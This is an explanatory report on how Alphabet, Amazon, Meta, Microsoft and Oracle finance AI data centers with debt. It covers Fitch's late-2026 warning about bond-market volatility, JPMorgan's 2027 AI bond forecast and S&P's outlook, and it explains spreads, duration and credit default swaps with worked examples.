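# Creditors, Fitch Ratings and the debt behind Big Tech's AI construction in November 2026

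## How Big Tech came to borrow for AI, and how lenders price the debt

The largest technology companies now borrow heavily to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2026, Fitch Ratings, a credit rating agency, warned that this borrowing would make bond markets more volatile, and the business broadcaster CNBC reported that creditors were examining Big Tech's AI debt more closely. The bank JPMorgan forecast that month that companies would raise $450 billion for AI in the public market for highly rated bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to the Chinese news item *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (中财网, 2026).

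Analysts call the main borrowers hyperscalers, meaning the largest operators of cloud services and data centers. The term usually covers Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta (Facebook's parent company), Microsoft and Oracle. Until recently, most of them seldom needed to borrow for construction. Software is expensive to write but costs very little to supply to one more customer, so cash came in faster than the companies could spend it. AI is more expensive to supply because each additional user takes up chips, electricity and floor space. In a report quoted in *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* (Ma, 2026), the rating agency Moody's describes a shift "from asset-light to asset-heavy models".

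### From cash to credit

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets such as data centers, chips and power equipment. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its customers after running costs. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, and a company can keep it or use it for dividends, share buybacks or acquisitions. While free cash flow is positive, a company can build without borrowing.

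Big Tech's free cash flow was still comfortably positive in 2025. MUFG's *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025) puts capex at five large technology companies, including Apple but not Oracle, at $342 billion in the year to November 2025, and the free cash flow left after that spending at $306 billion. Adding the two gives an operating cash flow of about $648 billion, so capex exceeded free cash flow but took only a little over half of operating cash flow.

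By November 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had already taken on $121 billion of debt that year, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in *More Big Tech company debt ‘would increase the macro risks’* (Edwards, 2025). Other counts of 2025 borrowing range from $70 billion (S&P) to more than $200 billion (MUFG), presumably because analysts include different companies and kinds of debt.

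Alphabet is the clearest case of a company that borrowed without having to. Its long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025, yet it ended the year with $126.8 billion in cash, according to Gerut's *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing* (2026). JPMorgan's analysts suspect that the richest companies are borrowing now to keep cash in reserve in case the economy worsens and borrowing costs soar, according to 东方财富网's *摩根大通：与AI相关的债券发行预计未来数年将保持火热* (2026). Debt is also cheap for the hyperscalers, whose bonds yielded about 5% in early 2026, and lenders, unlike new shareholders, have no claim on the profits if AI pays off. Competition makes borrowing more urgent because, as Gerut observes, each company sees building too much as less harmful than being left behind.

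In 2026 borrowing became harder to avoid, as the world's richest companies could no longer rely on their cash piles alone, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). JPMorgan's early estimate was that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would generate about $725 billion of operating cash flow in the year, according to IBTimes UK's *'Bonkers' AI Spending Spree Backfires*. Estimates of capex then climbed to about that level. PIMCO, a large bond manager, put the consensus for the five biggest hyperscalers at nearly $690 billion, and S&P predicted about $750 billion, or 38% of the five companies' revenue, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the spending estimates include Oracle and the cash flow estimate does not. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment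 To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at all six companies the agency follows, which are the same five plus SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029. This implies that capex overtakes operating cash flow in 2026, a year later than the MUFG chart might suggest.

In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) estimates that the low point will come in 2027, at about minus $200 billion for the hyperscalers combined. Brill runs North American investment-grade lending for the fund manager Invesco, whose portfolios may hold these companies' bonds. The table collects the totals, but its rows do not all cover the same companies, so it shows the direction and rough size of the change rather than exact growth rates.

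| Period | Capex | Free cash flow | Debt on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to November 2025 | $342 billion (MUFG) | $306 billion (MUFG) | About $420 billion at the end of 2025 (Gerut) |
| 2026 (forecast) | $690 billion (PIMCO) to $750 billion (The DESK) | Negative at all six companies (S&P Global Ratings) | Up $365 billion between the end of 2024 and November 2026 (Brill) |
| 2027 (forecast) | $870 billion (PIMCO) to over $1.3 trillion, with SpaceX (S&P Global Ratings) | About −$200 billion (Brill) | – |

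Brill points out that while hyperscaler debt grew by $365 billion, annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) grew by $323 billion. Lenders commonly judge a debt by comparing it with EBITDA, and by that measure the borrowing has barely stretched the companies. But EBITDA leaves out both capex and depreciation, the yearly charge for assets wearing out. A company's EBITDA can therefore grow fast while it spends more cash than it brings in because it is building, as was the case for the hyperscalers in 2026.

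### Ways of raising the money

The companies and their suppliers use several kinds of debt, which differ mainly in who owes the money and what the lender can claim if payments stop.

- A corporate bond is a company's promise to pay interest, usually twice a year, and to return the bond's face value on a fixed date. The whole company stands behind it, whatever becomes of any one data center.
- Leveraged finance covers the bonds and loans of borrowers with weaker credit ratings. Many neoclouds belong here: newer, smaller companies such as CoreWeave, which borrow to buy AI chips and then rent out the computing capacity.
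- In private credit, investment funds and insurers negotiate loans directly with the borrower, and no public market sets a price for them. Some of these loans have AI chips as collateral, which Edwards notes will be obsolete within a few years.
- For a securitized product, a sponsor pools income such as data-center rents and sells investors claims on the pool. Worldwide volume for data centers passed $30 billion in 2025, from just over $10 billion in 2024, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Private Credit, Tech Issuance fuelled by AI, and Increasing Leverage* (2026).
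- An off-balance-sheet vehicle is a separate company that borrows to build a data center, which the technology company then rents. The loan appears in the vehicle's accounts and not the tenant's, and the Bank for International Settlements has labeled private credit of this sort "shadow borrowing", as IESE Insight recounts.

Most of the borrowing is through ordinary bonds. JPMorgan forecasts that highly rated corporate bonds will raise more than four-fifths of the combined total from such bonds, leveraged finance and securitized products in 2027. Weaker borrowers can face very different conditions. The big companies could still borrow tens of billions in October 2026, but CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed levels that month, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

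### Who lends, and what a rating covers

Life insurers and pension funds have promised payments 30 or 40 years ahead, and bonds of similar length from strong companies give them a known income to meet those payments. Gerut names them as the traditional buyers of the longest bonds. In February 2026 Alphabet offered a 100-year bond, the first from a technology company in decades. Bond funds, which pool the savings of many investors, also buy on a large scale, as do foreigners, who bought about $304 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025.

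Most of these buyers also rely on rating agencies, which study a borrower's finances and publish an opinion, as a letter grade, on how likely it is to pay in full and on time. The three largest agencies are Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and the borrower usually pays the agency's fee. The top grade is AAA (Aaa at Moody's). Debt rated BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's) or higher is investment grade, also called high grade, and debt rated lower is speculative, or "junk". Many insurers and pension funds must hold mostly investment-grade debt or prefer to, so a company that falls below investment grade loses a large share of its potential lenders at once.

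In March 2026 Moody's rated Alphabet Aa2 and Meta Aa3, the third and fourth rungs from the top. It rated Oracle Baa2, two rungs above junk. S&P has since cut its rating of Oracle, and by August the extra yield on Oracle's bonds was close to that on junk debt, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026). Moody's said in the summer that the hyperscalers as a group faced no imminent risk to their investment-grade ratings.

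A rating is an agency's opinion about whether a borrower will pay its debt. It does not cover the bond's market price, which can fall by a tenth even if the bond keeps a top rating for its whole life.

### How to read a bond price

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to the end, provided the borrower pays. A buyer who pays $100 for a bond that will pay $105 in one year earns 5%. If similar bonds then come to market with a yield of 5.5%, nobody has a reason to pay $100 for the old one. Its price falls to about $99.53, at which the same $105 payment gives a 5.5% return. Yields and prices therefore always move in opposite directions.

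Traders measure yields in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the move from 5% to 5.5% is 50 basis points.

A corporate bond's credit spread is its extra yield over a government bond of similar maturity. If the US Treasury pays 4.5% and a company pays 5.28%, the spread is 78 basis points. The average spread on US investment-grade bonds was near that level in late November 2026, in the high 70s according to Brill. The spread compensates the lender for the risk of default, the difficulty of selling the bond quickly, and holding more of one company's debt than the lender would otherwise want. It can therefore widen even when nobody's opinion of the borrower has changed.

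Whether a bond looks attractive depends on whether the buyer looks at its yield or its spread over government debt. Brill says investment-grade yields are near the 80th percentile of their ten-year range, which draws investors who care about total income. Kevin SigRist, who runs investments for North Carolina's $143 billion pension system, told Gerut in March that yields near 5% were attractive but that spreads were "very, very tight". The fund held proportionally less of the hyperscalers' debt than the market did. Yields can be high while spreads are tight because most of the yield comes from the government's borrowing rate, and only a small part compensates investors for lending to a technology company.

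A credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, isolates that slice. Its annual price works like an insurance premium. In November 2025, five-year swaps on Oracle reached 80 basis points, the highest in about two years, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost $80,000 a year. Assuming, as is usual, that lenders recover 40% after a default, this implies a default risk of roughly 1.3% a year.

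When a company that already has bonds in the market sells more, it typically has to offer a little extra yield, called the new-issue concession, to draw buyers away from the existing ones. Alphabet and Meta paid 10 to 15 basis points over their existing debt, according to an analysis by the fund manager Janus Henderson that Gerut cites. On a $10 billion sale, that adds $10 million to $15 million a year in interest, a small amount for the borrower. It can matter more to people who own the older bonds, which now compete with a higher-yielding bond from the same company.

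How much more depends on duration. Duration is, roughly, the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point:

price change (in %) ≈ −duration × change in yield (in percentage points)

A bond that repays soon has a short duration, because its owner can soon reinvest at the new, higher yield. The owner of a long bond keeps earning the old rate for decades, so the bond's price has to fall much further to compensate. For a bond that trades at face value and pays interest twice a year, duration is [1 − (1 + y/2)^(−2n)] / y, where y is the yield as a decimal and n is the number of years to repayment. The next table applies the formula to bonds with a 5% yield and shows the effect of a 28-basis-point rise in the yield.

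| Years to repayment | Duration | Fall in price if the yield rises 28 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 12.6 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 15.5 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 5.6% |

Duration grows much more slowly than maturity because much of a long bond's value comes from the interest paid in its early years. The price of a 100-year bond is therefore only moderately more sensitive to changes in yield than that of a 30-year bond.

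### What volatility costs a lender who always gets paid

Suppose a pension fund owns $100 million of a strong technology company's bonds. The bonds have a spread of 50 basis points and a duration of 12, which at these yields means about 19 years to repayment. The company and its rivals then announce a lot of new borrowing, and the spread widens to 78 basis points while government yields stay the same. The spread has risen by 28 basis points, or 0.28 percentage points, so the bonds lose about 3.4% of their price (12 × 0.28), or $3.4 million.

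This example shows why lenders can worry about a borrower they are sure will repay. The borrower has not missed a payment, and nobody expects it to. The fund's loss equals about eight months of interest at the full 5% yield, but nearly seven years of the extra income it was earning for lending to a company instead of the government, which was half a percent, or $500,000, a year. At a spread of 50 basis points and a duration of 12, a widening of just over four basis points cancels a full year of that extra income.

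The effect of a wider spread depends on who holds the bond. An insurer that keeps the bond until it is repaid collects every payment, and its paper loss shrinks to zero as the repayment date approaches. But if it had waited to buy the same bond, it could have earned 0.28 of a percentage point more each year. A bond fund values its holdings daily, and clients who withdraw their money receive the lower price. If enough of them withdraw, the fund has to sell, which pushes prices down further. An investor who buys when the spread is 78 basis points gains if the spread returns to 50.

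Real losses have been both larger and smaller than this one. Axios reported that Oracle's $3.5 billion, 30-year bond fell roughly 8% within weeks of its October 2025 peak. Oracle did not default. 金融界, citing JPMorgan research, reported that spreads on some hyperscalers' debt widened by about 15 basis points in June and July 2026, when investors had to absorb about $75 billion of additional bonds, and narrowed somewhat in early August. For a bond with a duration of 12, that widening means a loss of about 1.8%.

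Analysts disagree about what the summer's move meant. JPMorgan, which earns fees from arranging bond sales, attributed it to investors' worries about how many more bonds were coming, not to the borrowers' basic credit quality. The bank also noted that securitized data-center debt held up better than AI companies' corporate bonds, according to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (ANI, 2026). This gives its reading some support, since doubts about the data centers themselves should have hurt both. S&P thought investors were also worried about debt growing fast relative to earnings. In a passage that Ma quotes, it wrote that they were "growing leery of quickly rising leverage".

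By September, investors in highly rated debt were cautious about AI-related borrowers but bid eagerly for bonds from banks and industrial companies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). They were not retreating from corporate bonds in general, but their caution about AI borrowers fits either explanation. Every new bond adds both to the supply that investors must absorb and to the debt that the company must repay, so spreads alone cannot show which is responsible. Credit quality clearly matters for Oracle, which has been downgraded and has near-junk spreads. For Alphabet or Amazon, JPMorgan's explanation is more plausible so far.

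## Fitch's warning that AI borrowing will make bond markets more volatile

Fitch linked AI to market volatility most directly on October 28, 2026, when it updated its view of global credit risks for the coming year. It returned to AI on November 24 in its 2027 outlook for government borrowers. The outlook was "neutral", but Fitch expected bond yields to stay above their 2026 average, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Fitch sets neutral global sovereign outlook for 2027*. Fitch also named AI-related shares and growing AI capital spending among the risks to the world economy, along with another interruption of Middle Eastern oil supplies, according to Now財經台's *警告全球經濟面對AI等潛在風險* (2026).

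The warning that AI borrowing will make bond markets more volatile combines claims that Fitch made separately. In late October it said that technology companies' borrowing, together with heavy sales of US Treasury bonds, was shaping funding conditions. It also said that bond yields could exceed its forecasts, and that a sharp change in expectations of what AI will earn could affect capital markets well beyond the AI companies. Fitch did not put a number on volatility in any of these accounts, such as a range for credit spreads in 2027, so it will be hard to judge later whether the warning was right.

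### How the warning hardened

A year earlier, Fitch treated AI as one of several concerns. Patrie (2025) wrote in *Global Risk Outlook 4Q25*, Fitch's quarterly survey of threats to credit, that booms in AI investment and private credit had increased concerns about a shock spreading from those sectors. On July 1, 2026, Fitch called AI and heavy spending on digital infrastructure key global credit risks, according to webindia123's *AI driving credit risk, may threaten jobs and tax revenues* (2026). Apart from debt, Fitch was concerned that AI might reduce jobs and tax revenue in developed economies. Later that month, it described the US credit outlook as increasingly dependent on confidence in AI investment, according to Times of Oman's *US credit outlook tied to AI investment confidence* (2026).

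Fitch made its strongest statement on July 28, when its Global Risk Outlook for the third quarter named an AI-related market correction and the conflict between the United States and Iran as the two dominant short-term risks to credit. Citing figures on share prices, borrowing and growth, Fitch argued that AI investment had grown so large that a correction could seriously damage the economy and capital markets as a whole.

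Those figures appear in a Reuters story carried by The Standard, *Fitch warns AI market correction emerging as major global credit risk* (2026). The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio of the S&P 500, which compares share prices with average inflation-adjusted earnings over ten years, had climbed close to its level in the late-1990s dotcom boom. US corporate bond issuance had risen 26% in the first half of 2026, largely because of AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX had together sold $182 billion of investment-grade bonds. Fitch also estimated that spending on information technology had directly added 1.4 percentage points to US economic growth in the first quarter, while rising share prices encouraged households to spend. A correction would therefore hurt the economy through both investment and consumption.

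Reuters, not Fitch, judged this the bluntest warning so far from a major rating agency and linked it to a fall in Asian AI shares the same day. Fitch also pointed to sources of instability other than AI. It used recent jumps in British and French government bond yields to show how worries about public finances could set off wider market volatility, according to Business Today's *Fitch Global Risk Outlook* (2026). It added that rising public debt could leave governments less able to respond to a financial shock.

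By October 28, Fitch thought that all the main risks had worsened during the third quarter. Zengin Okay's *Fitch* (2026), a story for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that Fitch saw warning signs in bond yields, which had risen because of higher inflation-adjusted interest rates, and in share prices, which reflected growing doubts about whether AI investment had gone too far. 第一财经's *惠誉警告称，人工智能热潮和收益率上升威胁全球市场* (2026) reports that Fitch said spending on AI infrastructure might exceed sustainable demand and then fall back sharply.

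第一财经 wrote that Fitch expected the ten-year Treasury yield to "reach" 4.8% by the end of 2027, but Zengin Okay wrote that Fitch expected it to fall to that level. If Zengin Okay is right, Fitch's central forecast was for a calmer bond market, with yields stabilizing and then declining. Volatility would come from risks to that forecast, such as a long disruption of oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

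In the same week, Fitch called the US credit outlook "broadly benign", according to Times of Oman's *US credit outlook remains broadly benign despite higher rates, AI funding risks* (2026). The table compares Fitch's October figures with those from July, which come from The Standard and 财联社's *关键时刻惠誉也来泼冷水* (2026).

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the US policy rate | Unchanged at 3.75% | 4.25% from December through 2027 |
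| Forecast for US growth in 2026 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Rise in US corporate bond issuance | 26% (first half) | 24.5% (first nine months) |
| What an AI correction could do | "Widespread" macroeconomic effects | A US recession, with output down 0.6% in 2027 |

Fitch became more worried about AI even as it raised its growth forecast. It attributed the better forecast to resilient consumers and AI-driven private investment, and greater dependence on that investment means growth would suffer more if it stopped. Fitch's central forecast for US growth in 2027 was 2.1%, and its adverse scenario lowers that by 2.7 percentage points.

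The "benign" verdict is also an average over very different borrowers. Investment-grade spreads were near multi-year lows in October, but yields on debt rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, had risen about 480 basis points since the start of the year. Fitch's default rate for US private credit reached a record 6.3% in the 12 months through September. Fitch did not attribute those defaults to AI, and expensive refinancing would explain many of them.

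### What a forecast of volatility predicts

A forecast of volatility is about the size of price swings in either direction, and it can come true in a year with no defaults or downgrades. A borrower defaults when it misses a payment, and is downgraded when a rating agency lowers its grade. Agencies also publish an "outlook" to show which way a rating may move. S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative on October 30 because of uncertainty about the company's capex and free cash flow, according to 东方财富网. Meta kept its rating.

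Traders usually measure volatility as the standard deviation of price changes, which is roughly the size of a typical move. For a corporate bond it depends on duration and on how much the yield moves:

price volatility ≈ duration × yield volatility

The yield has two parts, the government yield and the credit spread, so its volatility depends on how those parts move together:

yield volatility = √(g² + s² + 2ρgs)

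Here g is the volatility of the government yield, s is the volatility of the spread, and ρ is the correlation between them, from −1 (they always move in opposite directions) to 1 (they always move together). The formula has no separate term for the borrower's chance of default, which matters only to the extent that changes in it move the spread.

The correlation between government yields and spreads can greatly affect how much a corporate bond's price moves. In an ordinary market scare, investors sell company bonds and buy Treasuries, so spreads widen while government yields fall, and the two moves partly offset each other. Suppose that in a typical month the government yield moves by 20 basis points and the spread by 10. With a correlation of −0.5, the combined yield moves by about 17 basis points, and the price of a bond with a duration of 12 moves by about 2.1%. With a correlation of +0.5,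 the yield moves by about 26 basis points and the price by about 3.2%, which is roughly 50% more, even though neither the government yield nor the spread has become more volatile.

Fitch's October comments give a reason to think the correlation could rise, since the US Treasury and the technology companies are both seeking more money from the same investors. The measured effect on Treasuries has been slight so far. According to 东方财富网, the Bank for International Settlements studied 18 days with news about AI financing and found that the extra yield investors require for holding ten-year Treasuries rose by about 1.5 basis points, then fell back within two trading days.

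Oracle shows that the price of credit risk can rise sharply without a default. Five-year credit default swaps on the company rose from 80 basis points in November 2025 to a record 212 in July 2026, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). Insuring $10 million of its bonds then cost $212,000 a year, and an investor who had sold that insurance at the earlier price would have had a paper loss of close to $500,000. But Axios linked the jump to cheap open-source Chinese models, which might make it less profitable to rent out computing capacity. Because that concern is about Oracle's future earnings, the episode does not show that the supply of bonds alone moves prices.

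### How sound borrowers could still unsettle the market

The supply of new bonds could make prices swing even if every hyperscaler were certain to repay, because investors limit how much they lend to one company or industry. As they near those limits, they need extra yield to buy more, and that extra yield shrinks when new sales stop.

Companies worldwide had issued $599 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by November 29, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 观点网's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). By late October, large cloud companies and data-center developers accounted for about a third of the year's growth in global bond sales, according to Bloomberg figures that 东方财富网 cites.

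Size alone, though, would make spreads wide rather than volatile. If investors knew that a fixed amount was coming every month, they could set money aside and demand a suitable yield in advance. But AI companies have borrowed irregularly. They issued $115 billion in June and $80 billion in November up to the 29th, and averaged about $45 billion a month in the other nine months. Baird-Remba (2026), in *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite*, reports that credit strategists complain that "poorly telegraphed" issuance is straining investors' portfolios.

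A rough calculation suggests how much this irregularity could matter. According to JPMorgan, spreads on some hyperscalers' debt widened by about 15 basis points over the summer as investors took in about $75 billion of extra bonds. That is about 2 basis points for every $10 billion. At that rate, a month with $70 billion more borrowing than usual, as in June, would widen spreads by 14 basis points and lower the price of a bond with a duration of 12 by about 1.7%. A quiet month or two could then reverse the loss. The estimate rests on one episode and assumes that supply caused the whole move, which S&P disputes, so it is best read as an upper guess at the effect of supply in that period.

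A bond sale can also move the borrower's own spread by more. After Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in autumn 2025, its spread jumped by more than 0.75 percentage points, according to S&P data in City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market*. However, Oracle is the weakest of the large borrowers, and investors also learned from the size of the sale how much debt it was prepared to carry.

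Concentration is the most convincing part of the case. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon now make up about a third of the index of US corporate bonds rated AA, and a fifth of the equivalent euro-area index, according to 中财网. AA is one of the safest grades, and investors traditionally buy such bonds when markets are turbulent. In 2026 the average spread on AA bonds approached or exceeded the spread on some single-A bonds. Some Meta and Alphabet bonds paid more than those of the oil company BP or the industrial gas producer Air Products, both rated single A. An investor who sells riskier bonds to buy safer ones may therefore end up with more AI debt and greater exposure to the next large sale.

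Bond indexes generally give the most weight to the largest borrowers, so funds that track them have little choice but to put a larger share of their portfolios into companies that borrow heavily. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* describes technology exposure growing across such funds for this reason.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, notes that credit spreads and share prices have moved together much more closely in recent years. It says the hyperscalers' borrowing may make the bond market as dependent on a few companies as the stock market already is. If AI shares fell sharply in the kind of correction Fitch fears, the same companies' bonds would probably fall too, and because of the new borrowing, those bonds would be a larger part of what bond investors own.

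Regulation after the 2008 financial crisis also changed who holds corporate bonds, and open-ended funds, which may have to sell bonds when clients withdraw, have become more important. The OECD warns that investors who are more sensitive to price, or who use borrowed money, could make markets more vulnerable to shocks.

### How well the case has held up

Investors were already discussing the supply problem a year before Fitch's autumn statements. In December 2025, JPMorgan's Matthew Bailey feared that data-center financing would cause "supply indigestion", according to Treasury & Risk (2025), although there were no broad signs of panic in the credit market. AI borrowing then more than doubled, yet average investment-grade spreads were still near multi-year lows in October 2026. This is strong evidence against the broadest version of the warning, that AI debt will destabilize the entire corporate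 bond market. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower version, because an average over thousands of bonds can stay steady while AA bonds trade unusually.

Skiba, Sun and Greenwood (2026), who manage bond portfolios at BlueBay, part of RBC Global Asset Management, took a middle position in February. They expected the new supply to cause "near-term technical weakness rather than fundamental deterioration", meaning that prices would fall because of the number of bonds on sale, not because the borrowers' finances had worsened. They also thought strong balance sheets and steady demand would contain the pressure. Their argument is close to the strongest version of Fitch's, but they were less worried. Their forecast of nearly $500 billion in AI debt for 2026 has proved too low, so the market has been under more strain than they expected.

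JPMorgan's Nathaniel Rosenbaum told City AM that the surge in issuance was "a net positive" for credit quality overall. This can be true even if Fitch is right about volatility. When a company rated AA borrows more, the market's average rating improves, but investors also become more dependent on that company, which can lead to larger price swings.

A cut in AI spending could raise the prices of some AI bonds and lower others, which fits a forecast of volatility better than a forecast of general decline. In October, Fitch said that competition and cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could push companies to reconsider their spending plans over the next one to three years. If the hyperscalers lost faith in AI revenue and cut their capex, as in Fitch's scenario, they would need to borrow less and their free cash flow would recover. Owners of Alphabet's existing bonds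 might gain, at least at first. Neoclouds, chip suppliers and data-center developers would lose customers, and some of them have much more debt relative to their earnings than the hyperscalers do.

### S&P's outlook for 2027

On December 4, S&P Global Ratings (2026) forecast that investors would likely demand more compensation for risk in the coming year. The agency expects markets to stay open, with enough demand to meet borrowers' needs, including AI construction. Weaker borrowers may still pay more and lose access sooner, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026).

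S&P expects government and corporate bond yields to decline gradually as inflation falls, which should make borrowing cheaper. But it argues that spreads, the extra yield investors receive for taking risk, are unusually narrow and could widen considerably. If government yields fell by 20 basis points and a company's spread widened by 50, the company would pay 30 basis points more to borrow. That would have little effect on strong borrowers but could hurt a company with a lot of debt to refinance.

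S&P is more specific than Fitch about who would be hurt, and focuses less on a stock market crash. It lists heavy debt, complex financing structures, uncertain customer adoption and falling prices for AI output as the risks to AI-related credit. It now says the six largest hyperscalers could invest more than $1.4 trillion in 2027, up from its August forecast of more than $1.3 trillion. S&P also expects unsettled markets, though it does not present AI borrowing as the sole cause. Alexandre Birry, who leads its credit research, said that "volatility will remain a feature in 2027".

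S&P expects global bond issuance to grow by only 2.7% in 2027, after strong growth in 2026, which makes a general surge in borrowing unlikely. JPMorgan, however, expects high-grade AI bond sales to grow by about 22%. The two forecasts cover different markets, but if both are roughly right, AI companies will make up a larger share of new bonds, and the market will become more concentrated.

Moody's, the other large agency, also expects global credit conditions to weaken in 2027 as financing costs and energy prices strain borrowers, according to a November 10 forecast reported in Business Standard's *Higher financing costs to weaken global credit conditions in 2027* (2026). Like S&P, it expects the most indebted companies to suffer most. Some of the most exposed companies have no part in the AI boom. S&P classes 13% of nonfinancial companies in emerging markets as having fragile liquidity,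 meaning little cash or credit to fall back on, and they must compete with the hyperscalers for capital while global yields are high and the dollar is strong.

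## JPMorgan's forecast of $450 billion in AI bonds and $1.4 trillion in spending

JPMorgan strategists Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum made the 2027 forecast in a research note that the press reported on November 26, 2026. They expect $450 billion of high-grade bonds, up from $368 billion in 2026, plus $65 billion from leveraged finance and $25 billion to $35 billion from securitized products, according to 东方财富网. They expect AI-related capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion, then grow much more slowly. By early 2028, quarterly spending might be no higher than in the previous quarter.

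In their longer forecast, the industry adds 151 gigawatts of data-center capacity from 2027 to 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion. Analysts measure data centers by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt could supply about 750,000 homes, according to Value The Markets' *JPMorgan Forecasts Surge in AI and Data Center Investments*. About $2.9 trillion would come from equity, mostly the companies' own cash flow. Equity here means money that nobody has to repay, including reinvested profits and money raised by selling new shares.

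On these figures, high-grade borrowing rises 22% in 2027 while capex nearly doubles. That $450 billion of borrowing equals about 32% of the year's capex, and the total of about $545 billion across all three kinds of debt equals 39%.

Each new gigawatt costs about $46 billion, probably much of it for chips. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) describes JPMorgan's midyear outlook, which gives an example of investment at $15 million per megawatt, or $15 billion per gigawatt. That presumably covers only the building and its power supply. If so, chips and other computing equipment account for roughly two-thirds of the $46 billion.

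Hamid and Rosenbaum expect financing to shift from buildings to this hardware. They think that by 2031 companies may need four times as much financing for GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, as for power equipment. JPMorgan had already called loans backed by AI chips the next phase of AI finance in August, and said the market for them could eventually reach several trillion dollars, according to 金融界. Because chips become outdated much faster than buildings, lenders that take chips as collateral need to be repaid sooner. Companies will also have to replace the chips in existing data centers, so they could still need financing after construction slows.

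JPMorgan had also forecast $450 billion of bonds in 2026 from all technology, media and telecom companies, whether or not the money was for AI. In August it raised that forecast to $540 billion, including $317 billion from hyperscalers. The bank expects AI borrowing to grow, but readers who confuse the two forecasts could think it cut its estimate from $540 billion to $450 billion.

JPMorgan's 2026 figure of $368 billion is also lower than some other counts, at least partly because it includes only public high-grade bonds. Goldman Sachs (2026), for example, had counted nearly $500 billion before the year ended.

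### Bonds sold in 2027 will pay for building in 2028

Dividing one year's bonds by the same year's capex is a misleading measure of how much the companies rely on debt. Most data centers take several years to build, and developers need the money before they start. Hamid and Rosenbaum point out that much of what companies raise in 2027 will therefore pay for construction in 2028.

The delay between raising money and spending it matters a lot when spending doubles in a year. The table shows high-grade bonds as a share of capex if companies spend the money in the year they raise it, and if they spend all of it a year later. It assumes capex of a little over $700 billion in 2026, as "nearly double" implies, and $1.4 trillion in both 2027 and 2028.

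| Year of the spending | Share if companies spend the money at once | Share if they spend it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 50% | – |
| 2027 | 32% | 26% |
| 2028 | – | 32% |

If companies spend the money they raise immediately, the share of capex funded by high-grade bonds seems to fall from half to a third. If they spend it a year later, the share rises from 26% to 32%. The 2027 share is probably between 26% and 32%, and the steep fall from 2026 is largely due to timing.

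A company can also use the proceeds of an ordinary bond for almost anything, so some of the $450 billion may repay older bonds or be held in reserve instead of paying for construction.

The forecast's three kinds of debt, which total $545 billion, leave out private credit, so the companies would not pay the other 61% of capex entirely from their own cash. In June JPMorgan estimated that AI construction would need $1.4 trillion of "alternative capital" over five years, or $280 billion a year. Adding that $280 billion brings borrowing to about $825 billion, or 59% of 2027 capex. The five-year forecast implies the same share, since subtracting $2.9 trillion of equity from the $7 trillion total leaves $4.1 trillion of debt. High-grade bonds alone would pay for about a third of the construction.

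### How $5 trillion became $7 trillion

Hamid's team published its first five-year estimate on November 10, 2025. It put the cost of the AI build-out at $5 trillion or more, possibly as much as $7 trillion, according to InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025). In June 2026 the bank raised its main estimate from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, and 金融界's *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026) lists where the money would come from. The table compares the three forecasts. Figures marked "implied" are calculated by adding or subtracting the others.

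| | November 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2026 to 2030 | To 2030 | 2027 to 2031 |
| Total cost | $5.1 trillion | $5.5 trillion | $7 trillion |
| High-grade bonds | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion | – |
| Leveraged finance | $150 billion | $350 billion | – |
| Securitized products | Up to $200 billion | $300 billion | – |
| Private credit and other sources | $1.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion | – |
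| Own cash flow and new equity | About $1.9 trillion (implied) | $1.4 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| All debt | About $3.3 trillion (implied) | $4.1 trillion | $4.1 trillion (implied) |

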